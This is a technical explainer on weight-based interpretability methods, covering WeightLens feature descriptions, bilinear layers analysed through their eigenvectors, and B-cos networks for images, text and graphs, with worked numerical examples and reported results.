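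Both example features come from Gemma 2 2B and respond to the word "all". The layer 18 feature's weight vector has its largest dot products with the token embeddings of "All", "all" and "ALL", so its weights are easy to read. For the layer 20 feature, the top tokens are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activates it.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues traced what activated the two features in the prompt "The team completed all". The embedding of "all" contributed 60.67 to the feature in layer 18, far more than anything else. It contributed only 8.91 to the feature in layer 20, which received almost as much, 8.03, from the feature in layer 18. The later feature's weights therefore point partly towards the output of the earlier one, which a list of tokens can't show. The embedding of "Penh" has a larger dot product with the weights, but by layer 20 the hidden state at that word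 includes what the earlier layers added, so it no longer looks like the embedding.

The WeightLens method finds candidate tokens for a feature in two ways. It lists the tokens whose embeddings have unusually large dot products with the feature's input weights, then adds the tokens already linked to earlier features whose output vectors match those weights unusually well. It then feeds each candidate to the model alone and keeps those that activate the feature. It kept at least one token for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The method works worst in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where many features depend on context.

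The check can also discard words that correctly indicate what a feature responds to. One feature in layer 3 of Gemma responds to Python code for drawing charts, and its weights connect it to an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". These words don't activate it on their own, so WeightLens drops them. It keeps "receptor", which activates the feature on its own and also appears in many of the texts that activate it most strongly. The resulting description is accurate but doesn't mention charts.

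## Bilinear layers and their eigenvectors

Without its Swish function, a gated neuron becomes a bilinear unit, which multiplies two dot products. Its two weight vectors exactly determine the input it responds to most. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed layers of these units because they are much easier to analyse mathematically than standard layers.

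If the weight vectors are w and v, the unit outputs

g(x) = (w · x)(v · x)

Leave biases aside for now. The unit is nonlinear even without an activation function, since doubling the input quadruples the output.

### The preferred input of one unit

Let ŵ and v̂ be the two weight vectors rescaled to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. For any input x,

(ŵ · x)(v̂ · x) = ¼((ŵ + v̂) · x)² − ¼((ŵ − v̂) · x)²

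The vectors ŵ + v̂ and ŵ − v̂ are perpendicular, because their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. Any part of the input along ŵ − v̂ lowers the output, and any part at right angles to both vectors has no effect. The best input of a given length therefore lies entirely along ŵ + v̂, the direction that bisects the angle between the weight vectors (unless they are exactly opposite). At length 1, the unit's output is then

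‖w‖ ‖v‖ (1 + cos θ) / 2

If w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), which are perpendicular, the unit outputs x₁x₂. Its preferred input of length 1 is (0.71, 0.71), which gives an output of 1/2. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 0, so reading either weight vector as a template would pick out an input to which the unit doesn't respond at all. Lengthening w to (3, 0) triples every output but doesn't change the preferred input, so the sum w + v, which is now (3, 1), would also be a misleading template.

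The opposite input, (−0.71, −0.71), also gives 1/2 because the two minus signs cancel. A bilinear unit therefore responds equally to a picture and its negative, whereas an ordinary unit's score changes sign when its input does.

### From units to class scores

A class score adds up many units, each with its own output weight uₐ:

z(x) = Σₐ uₐ (wₐ · x)(vₐ · x) = xᵀQx, with Q = Σₐ uₐ wₐvₐᵀ

The entry Qᵢⱼ is the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ in xᵀQx. Since xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, only the sum Qᵢⱼ + Qⱼᵢ matters, so both entries can be replaced with their average. This gives the symmetric part S = (Q + Qᵀ)/2. The discarded part A = (Q − Qᵀ)/2 adds nothing to xᵀQx, because Aᵀ = −A implies xᵀAx = −xᵀAx, and so xᵀAx = 0.

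Every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of length 1, which the matrix only stretches: Seᵢ = λᵢeᵢ. The numbers λᵢ are the eigenvalues. In terms of these,

z(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ · x)²

For an input of length 1, the squares add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and it equals λ₁ at the inputs e₁ and −e₁. The preferred input of a class score is thus the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

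For example, adding a unit that computes x₁² to the one that computes x₁x₂ gives eigenvalues of 1.21 and −0.21. The sum responds most to the input (0.92, 0.38), which is halfway between the directions that the two units respond to most individually, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71).

### Digits and clothing

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed these eigenvectors for networks trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST. Each network had an embedding matrix E, which turned the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, followed by one bilinear layer and one output per class. As with whitened pixels, each eigenvector e corresponds to a picture, Eᵀe. These pictures need not be perpendicular or equally long, so the picture for the top eigenvector may differ from the class's preferred image, which is the top eigenvector of EᵀSE.

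For digits, the top eigenvector usually resembles the whole digit or a characteristic curve. For clothing, it detects an edge in a particular place, such as the gap between trouser legs. The first two eigenvectors for the digit 5 detect its top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect its bottom part. A linear classifier would have to fit all of these into one class template. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues lower the score and mostly show strokes that a 5 doesn't have, such as an upward curve at the top right.

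The top eigenvector can still be a poor guide to the class. In the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found that the three images that most activated the top eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels the response to 4s.

Pearce and colleagues trained each network five times and found cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between the top eigenvectors of different runs, with higher values for larger networks. In the earlier paper, keeping 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and the later paper reports a loss of only 0.01% with a handful.

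Without regularisation, the eigenvectors had large values at a few pixels near the edge of the image, which are almost always black. Adding random noise to the training images removed these values and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. This makes sense because a large weight on a normally black pixel now adds noise to every image's score. According to the paper's main text, noise also reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but measurements in its appendix show an increase. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did reduce the number but hardly changed how the eigenvectors looked.

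Pearce and colleagues tested whether the eigenvectors affect the network's answers by using them to construct adversarial perturbations. They chose one eigenvector from a set of ten and calculated an image whose dot product is 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. Adding such an image for the digit 3 to the inputs made the network misclassify many digits as 3s, and lowered accuracy far more than adding the same image with its pixels shuffled. The added image didn't look like a 3, even though the eigenvector did.

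### Recovering a hidden target image

In 2023, Stephen Casper challenged other researchers to study a small convolutional network he had trained on MNIST digits and work out the rule he had used to label them. He later gave the rule in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. For each image, he had added up the absolute differences between its pixels and those of one chosen image of a handwritten 1. Images with a small or large total got the label 1, and those in between got 0.

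Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, solved the challenge by examining a layer of 200 units. Using activation maximisation and other methods, they identified 48 units that detect the target image and 31 that detect its negative. Their reconstructed rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. They also had a hint, because Casper had published the target image.

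Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on a version of this task. The correct answer was "true" if an image had a high cosine similarity with the target or with its complement, which is the target with black and white swapped. They subtracted the "false" output from the "true" output and decomposed the difference into eigenvectors. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were close to zero. Its eigenvector matched the target where it was positive and the complement where it was negative, and it was enough for the task by itself. Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to fit peculiarities of the training images and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

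A little algebra explains why one eigenvector is enough. Let t be the target, with brightnesses between 0 and 1, so that its complement is 1 − t. Then

x · t − x · (1 − t) = 2x · (t − ½)

where ½ stands for a uniformly grey image. This number is high for images like the target and low for images like the complement, so squaring its distance from a middle value detects both. If all the pixels of x are black or white, Casper's distance depends on the same dot product:

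Σⱼ |xⱼ − tⱼ| = Σⱼ tⱼ − 2x · (t − ½)

Most pixels in MNIST are close to black or white, so the two versions of the rule nearly agree.

The middle value also explains why the network needed biases. In Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's reconstruction, the label is 0 when x · (t − ½) lies between −17,305 and −7,762, in the brightness units they used. The middle of this range is about −12,500, but a square without a bias is smallest at 0. Adding a bias, as in (x · (t − ½) + 12,500)², moves the minimum to the middle of the range. Pearce and colleagues found that biases helped greatly on this task, but not in ordinary digit classification.

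With biases b and c, a unit computes

(w · x + b)(v · x + c) = (w · x)(v · x) + (cw + bv) · x + bc

The linear term in the middle changes sign with x, so x and −x no longer get the same score. One can still calculate eigenvectors by appending a constant 1 to every input, but because that entry is fixed, the top eigenvector no longer gives the exact preferred input.

This test is close to a best case for the eigenvector method, since a single bilinear unit can compute the hidden rule almost exactly. The method can't be applied to the convolutional network that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had to analyse, which someone else had trained. Still, the result shows that when one template determines the labels, training can put that template in the top eigenvector, where a researcher can find it without any data.

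### Language models

In a language model, the eigenvectors are hidden states rather than pictures, and a researcher must first choose an output direction to decompose. Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders. In a six-layer bilinear model trained on simple stories, they studied a feature that makes words such as "good" more likely after a negation such as "not".

The feature becomes active when the hidden state represents both a negation and negative sentiment, and either one alone has almost no effect. This is again the product x₁x₂, whose eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2. The feature's two dominant eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. Sentiment by itself activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, but adding a negation increases the positive contribution. When the feature was active, the score from these two eigenvectors correlated with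 its true activation at 0.76.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but they also tested many features in three models with up to 335 million parameters. On text where a feature was active, a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation, and two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features.

These figures depend heavily on the autoencoder. Training it for 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The language model's weights did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of output directions.

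### When eigenvectors mix patterns

A class score can depend on several patterns, and its eigenvectors needn't match any of them. Let L and R again be pictures of length 1 of a left-facing and a right-facing horse, and suppose that the score is (L · x)² + (R · x)². If L and R are perpendicular, each horse scores 1 and so does their two-headed blend, which scored higher than either horse in a linear classifier. But pictures of horses overlap. If their cosine is 0.5, the eigenvectors point along L + R and L − R, with eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5. The preferred input is then the two-headed horse, which scores 1.5, while each real horse scores 1.25.

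Eigenvectors of the same score are perpendicular, so they can't equal L and R here. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect this perpendicularity to limit how well eigenvectors can be interpreted, and suggest combining them with sparse autoencoders. In a one-layer language model, their top eigenvector for predicting "swim" responded to phrases such as "love to", but also to text about putting on clothes, because "swim" is the start of "swimsuit".

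Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to take the components seriously. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, they show that in an idealised form of training, each perpendicular component's strength changes independently of the others. However, the derivation assumes that the network's components already line up with those of the correct solution. In the horse example, those components would still be L + R and L − R.

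### The cost of changing the architecture

The exact decomposition applies only to bilinear layers, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed language models still use gated layers by default. Bilinear layers seem to perform only slightly worse. In a comparison by Pearce and colleagues, a model with SwiGLU layers needed 6% less data than a bilinear one to reach the same loss, but the two were almost equal after the same training time. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, found practically no difference between the two types of layer in 500-million-parameter models. Making attention bilinear as well required about 4% more data, though Riggs's estimate of the effect ranges from 15% worse to 10% better.

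*Tensor Methods for Language Models* concludes that a bilinear layer must be trained from scratch, but Pearce and colleagues converted an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, TinyLlama. They gradually reduced β in its gate function, z / (1 + e^(−βz)), from 1 to 0, where the function becomes z/2. After 400 million tokens of further training, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy that had kept its gates, and the gap was still shrinking. The eigenvectors describe the converted model, which may not work in the same way as the original.

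*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a bilinear autoencoder on its hidden states. This makes the autoencoder's weights readable, but not the language model's.

### Stacking bilinear layers

In a network with two bilinear layers, the second layer's eigenvectors are hidden states rather than images. Each entry of the hidden state is a quadratic function of the image x, so a second-layer eigenvector with eigenvalue λ contributes λ(xᵀMx)² to the score, where the matrix M depends on the eigenvector. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg decompose M into its own eigenvectors, which can be viewed as images. But with 300 dimensions per layer, each digit has 300 × 300 = 90,000 of these first-layer eigenvectors, and a third layer would raise the number to 27 million.

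Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid this growth by looking for the directions in each layer that matter most to the whole network's output. They trained a network with three bilinear layers on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and could remove about 70% of its dimensions without losing accuracy. The first two layers were nearly linear, with about 90% of their weight norm on products of an input and the constant 1. They could therefore trace the last layer's top eigenvectors back to the pixels almost as if these were ordinary filters, and the resulting pictures look like typical digits.

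This shortcut may fail in deeper networks if their early layers multiply more of their inputs together. The readable networks, with one to four layers, were also 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than comparable ReLU networks, although a purely linear model reached only 23% accuracy.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) measure how similarly two bilinear networks behave. They calculate the measure exactly from the weights, without running the networks. It averages over Gaussian-distributed inputs, including ones that would never occur in practice.

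One test used a digit classifier trained to answer 9 whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Comparing the network's outputs on ordinary images barely revealed the change, because similarity between the periods before and after this training was only 0.09 lower than similarity within each period. With the weight-based measure, the gap was 0.24, and 0.43 for the output for 9 alone. The weight-based comparison requires a copy of the network from before the change. It identifies the affected output but does not produce a picture of the diamond.

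## B-cos networks, trained to align weights with inputs

Bilinear layers let a researcher calculate which input a unit responds to most, but that input may never occur. B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues introduced for image classification, address this by training the weights to align with inputs that do occur.

### The B-cos unit

An ordinary unit's dot product is ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ. A B-cos unit first rescales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and then raises the size of the cosine to a power B while keeping its sign:

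output = ‖x‖ |cos θ|ᴮ sgn(cos θ) = |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ (ŵ · x)

Here sgn is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. With B = 1, the unit computes the ordinary dot product of ŵ and the input. For an input of length 1 at 60 degrees to the weights, the cosine is 0.5, so the output is 0.5 with B = 1 and 0.25 with B = 2.

Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the output can't exceed ‖x‖, and it reaches this bound only if the input points in the same direction as the weights. Among inputs of a given length, the unit therefore still responds most to the one along its weight vector. B changes only how quickly the response drops as the input turns away from that direction.

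The output still depends on the input's length. With weights (3, 4) and B = 2, the perfectly aligned input (0.6, 0.8) gives 1, while the longer but less well aligned input (10, 0) gives 3.6. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) describes the key property as being that, if B is much larger than 1, an output well above zero implies a cosine close to 1. At B = 2, the usual value for images, this is only a tendency.

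### How training pulls weights towards inputs

A B-cos unit's weights have a fixed length, so training can raise its output for a given input only by turning the weights towards that input, whereas an ordinary unit's output can also grow by lengthening its weights. A stack of B-cos units reaches its highest output only if the units in every layer align with their inputs. Böhle and colleagues train the network with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which rewards a high score for the correct class and low scores for the others. They call the resulting pull on the weights alignment pressure. A higher B strengthens it, because poor alignment then reduces a unit's output more.

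The weights don't always need a fixed length. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out that batch normalisation after a B-cos layer cancels the effect of any change in the weights' length. They left the weights at their original lengths and still got good results.

Böhle and colleagues illustrate the effect of B with two clusters of points in a plane, keeping one in place and moving the other. With B = 1, the best weights for recognising the fixed cluster change a great deal, because they depend on the boundary between the two clusters. With a high B, the weights point towards the fixed cluster both before and after the move.

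A simpler version has one input of length 1 per class. The class to recognise lies at an angle of 0 degrees. Suppose the best weights give it a positive output that exceeds the rival's by as much as possible. Their angles are then

| B | Rival at 60° | Rival at −60° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −60° | 60° |
| 2 | −15° | 15° |
| 4 | −4° | 4° |

With B = 1, the weights point along the difference between the two inputs, as in a linear classifier. With B = 2, the competing class still visibly influences the weights, and with B = 4, they almost match the class itself.

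In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) call the weights of a high-B unit "angular prototypes". They contrast these prototypes with the weights that Kindermans and colleagues studied, which needn't resemble the signal because they have to cancel distractors.

But this cancelling is useful, and alignment interferes with it. The first section's filter (3, −4) recovers a signal along (1, 0.5) however strong a distractor along (4, 3) is. In a B-cos unit with B = 2, the same weights give 0.036 for the signal alone and 0.007 after adding a distractor of strength 1. Weights along the signal would give a larger output, but they would also respond to the distractor, whose cosine with the signal is 0.98. Later layers could still separate the two by subtracting one unit's output from another's.

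### The map that gets displayed

For a particular input, a B-cos layer multiplies each row of weights by a number, |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹. It is therefore a linear map whose entries depend on the input. Multiplying the maps of all the layers gives a single one:

f(x) = W(x) x

ReLU networks also have such input-dependent templates, but their biases usually add a term to the score that the template doesn't include. B-cos networks leave out biases, so applying the map to the input gives the full score. They don't need ReLUs either, because a unit with B above 1 is already nonlinear.

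Suppose a B-cos network with B = 2 has two first-layer units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a second-layer unit with weights (0.6, 0.8). For the input (0.8, 0.6), the first layer outputs 0.64 and 0.36, and the second-layer unit outputs 0.615. The map for this input is (0.439, 0.439), whose dot product with (0.8, 0.6) is also 0.615. For the input (1, 0), the map is (0.36, 0), and neither map is a weight vector stored in the network.

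The published pictures show rows of W(x). When the row for a dog class looks like the dog in the photograph, the network has assembled that image from many weight vectors, scaled according to the photograph, rather than storing the image itself.

The pictures also depend on how Böhle and colleagues encode and display colour. They give the network six numbers per pixel, which are red, green, blue and 1 minus each of these. With only the first three, a black pixel would be all zeros and couldn't contribute to any score. Using all six also lets them convert the weights at each pixel back into a colour. They show only the pixels whose total contribution to the score is positive, so some of the pictures' clarity comes from leaving out the evidence against the class. They also make pixels with small weights more transparent.

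### Results on images

On CIFAR-10, a nine-layer B-cos network with B = 2 and no other nonlinearity classified 91.5% of images correctly. Böhle and colleagues then built each unit from two B-cos units, keeping only the larger output. This raised accuracy to 93.2%, about the same as the 93.0% of a standard 56-layer network. Accuracy fell from a high of 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5. As B increased over this range, the maps looked more like the objects and scored better on a localisation test.

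For this test, researchers combine images of different classes into a grid. They multiply each entry of a class's map by the corresponding input value, which gives that value's contribution to the class's score. The localisation score is the share of positive contributions that falls on the image of that class. Contributions spread evenly over the grid would score 11% on a 3-by-3 grid and 25% on a 2-by-2 grid.

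Böhle and colleagues compared B-cos networks with ordinary ones on ImageNet. They explained the ordinary networks using Integrated Gradients, a common method that adds up gradients along a path to the image. The table shows some of the 2023 results, in percent. The vision transformers used 2-by-2 grids and the other networks 3-by-3.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, B-cos | Localisation, ordinary | Localisation, B-cos |
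|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 26.9 | 90.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 23.0 | 92.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5 | 77.5 | 23.1 | 69.6 |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 39.8 | 69.8 |
| Vision transformer, base | 75.3 | 74.4 | 42.1 | 74.6 |
| The same with four initial convolutional layers | 76.8 | 77.1 | 42.0 | 86.5 |

The loss in accuracy is small for the older convolutional networks and the larger transformers, but considerable for the tiny transformer and ConvNeXt. Böhle and colleagues note that others had carefully tuned the training procedure for ConvNeXt. They also trained most of the conventional convolutional networks without biases, and the B-cos versions did about as well as these or better. For these networks, the loss in accuracy seems to come from removing the biases rather than from alignment.

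Transformers needed few changes, because attention already computes a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. Their maps are slightly incomplete, though, because a vision transformer adds a learned vector to each patch to mark its position, and the map for the image leaves out what these vectors contribute.

The localisation scores are strong evidence that the maps highlight the right object. They are weaker evidence of which features of the object matter, since a map that covered the whole object evenly would get a perfect score. The grids also contain only images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence.

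### Converting trained networks

The first B-cos networks took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size, and researchers had to train them from scratch. Arya and colleagues instead start from an ordinary trained network, set B to 2, remove the biases and continue training. Across 12 networks, the converted networks were on average 2.5 percentage points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and reached the accuracy of those networks 5.2 times as fast. The two largest transformers with initial convolutional layers never reached the accuracy of their counterparts trained from scratch.

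A converted ResNet-18 was more accurate than the original, at 71.5% against 69.8%, though it had also had up to 90 more passes through the training images. Its localisation score was 87.6%, compared with 47.2% if it kept its biases and 21.4% for the ordinary network's own map. Making the map complete by removing the biases thus seems to matter a great deal, in addition to alignment.

### Language models

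In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT and two related language models into B-cos networks that classify text, mostly with B = 1.5. A token's contribution is the dot product of its embedding with the map. BERT's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on news topics and hate speech, and from 94.1% to 89.9% on film reviews.

Wang and colleagues also measured the cosines between weights and inputs throughout the network, on 100 texts from the hate speech dataset. Alignment was generally higher with B = 1.5 and B = 2.5 than with B = 1 or in ordinary BERT. When B was raised from 1.5 to 2.5, the best-aligned pairs of weights and inputs became more aligned, but some others had very low cosines. Wang and colleagues suggest that some weights specialise in particular inputs and so match others badly.

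Explanations didn't steadily improve as B increased either. To test them, Wang and colleagues hid the tokens with the largest contributions and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger drop indicates that the explanation had found tokens the model relied on.

| B | Accuracy on hate speech (%) | Drop in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6 | 55.1 |
| 1.5 | 78.1 | 59.6 |
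| 2 | 77.5 | 54.4 |
| 2.5 | 73.6 | 27.1 |

At high B, only a few tokens had contributions far from zero, so the ranking of the rest meant little. The model also relied more on misleading clues, such as the word "black". People had labelled 49% of the test texts containing that word as toxic. Ordinary BERT classified 53% of them as toxic, while the B-cos versions classified 57% as toxic at B = 1.5 and 74% at B = 2.5.

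Five annotators rated explanations for 50 texts. They understood the B-cos model's explanations (with B = 1.5) more easily, and agreed with them more, than three alternatives for ordinary BERT. These ratings measure how convincing people find an explanation, which Wang and colleagues distinguish from faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects the model's computation.

### Graph networks

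Graph networks process objects (nodes) and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The network repeatedly combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) shows that if the network combines them by simple addition and otherwise uses B-cos units, its output is still a single linear map of the input.

In Groß and colleagues' clearest test, the correct explanation is known. Each molecule contains a ring of six carbon atoms with two halogen atoms attached, and the network has to identify the halogen and the positions of the two atoms on the ring. They compared the eight atoms with the largest contributions to the eight that determine the answer, measuring overlap as the number of atoms in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.96 for the B-cos network and 0.83 for Integrated Gradients,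 the best of three alternatives. On digits converted into graphs, the figures were 0.91 and 0.63.

The B-cos network was less accurate than the ordinary network at predicting activity against lung cancer cells (0.72 versus 0.80, where 1 is perfect) and HIV inhibition (0.73 versus 0.79). It was more accurate on the digit graphs (0.93 versus 0.86).

Groß and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with a known explanation measures how plausible an explanation is. They consider faithfulness guaranteed because the contributions add up exactly to the output. They also warn that good explanations can create a "false sense of security" about a model that isn't accurate enough to use safely.

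### Does a legible map explain the decision?

As with ReLU networks, we learn little just from knowing that a map gives the exact score. A B-cos map is the one the layers actually apply, but it includes the cosine factors as fixed numbers, although they change with the input.

A single unit with weights (0.6, 0.8), B = 2 and input (1, 0) has the map (0.36, 0.48). This would lead one to expect that raising the second coordinate by 0.01 raises the output by 0.0048. The true increase is about twice that, because the input also becomes better aligned with the weights. The map correctly divides up the existing score, but someone who wants to know what would change the decision also needs the gradient. The map also doesn't explain why the cosines had the values they did, and in a deep network, setting those values is much of the computation.

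A faithful map can also be hard to read. In 2023, Böhle and colleagues found B-cos networks whose maps highlighted the edges of every image. These networks had apparently learned to use the edges in place of biases. The edges raised the scores of all classes, and features of the object then lowered the scores of the wrong ones. Subtracting the average map of all classes made the object visible again. It also helped to change the training targets so that the network no longer had to give wrong classes strongly negative scores, which solved the problem too. The legibility of a map therefore depends partly on how the training task rewards evidence for and against each class.

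Legible maps still help reveal when a network classifies images for bad reasons. In the 2022 network, for example, several hidden units responded mainly to watermarks. *FaCT* (2025) extends this analysis by combining B-cos networks with sparse autoencoders. It calculates how much each learned concept contributes to a class score and shows where the concept appears in the image.

Legible pictures may not require B-cos training. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) argue that the weights of ordinary networks already align with their inputs in a meaningful way. They leave the network unchanged but replace each ReLU's abrupt switch with a gradual one when calculating the map. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, these maps did better than gradients in 46 of 60 comparisons and worse in seven. The researchers did not compare them directly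 with B-cos networks, and the maps no longer add up to the network's score.

Satkiewicz and colleagues also repeatedly added the map for a chosen class to photographs. After ten steps towards "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostrich. These pictures are easy to recognise, but they show what would raise the ostrich score rather than why the network gave its original answer.
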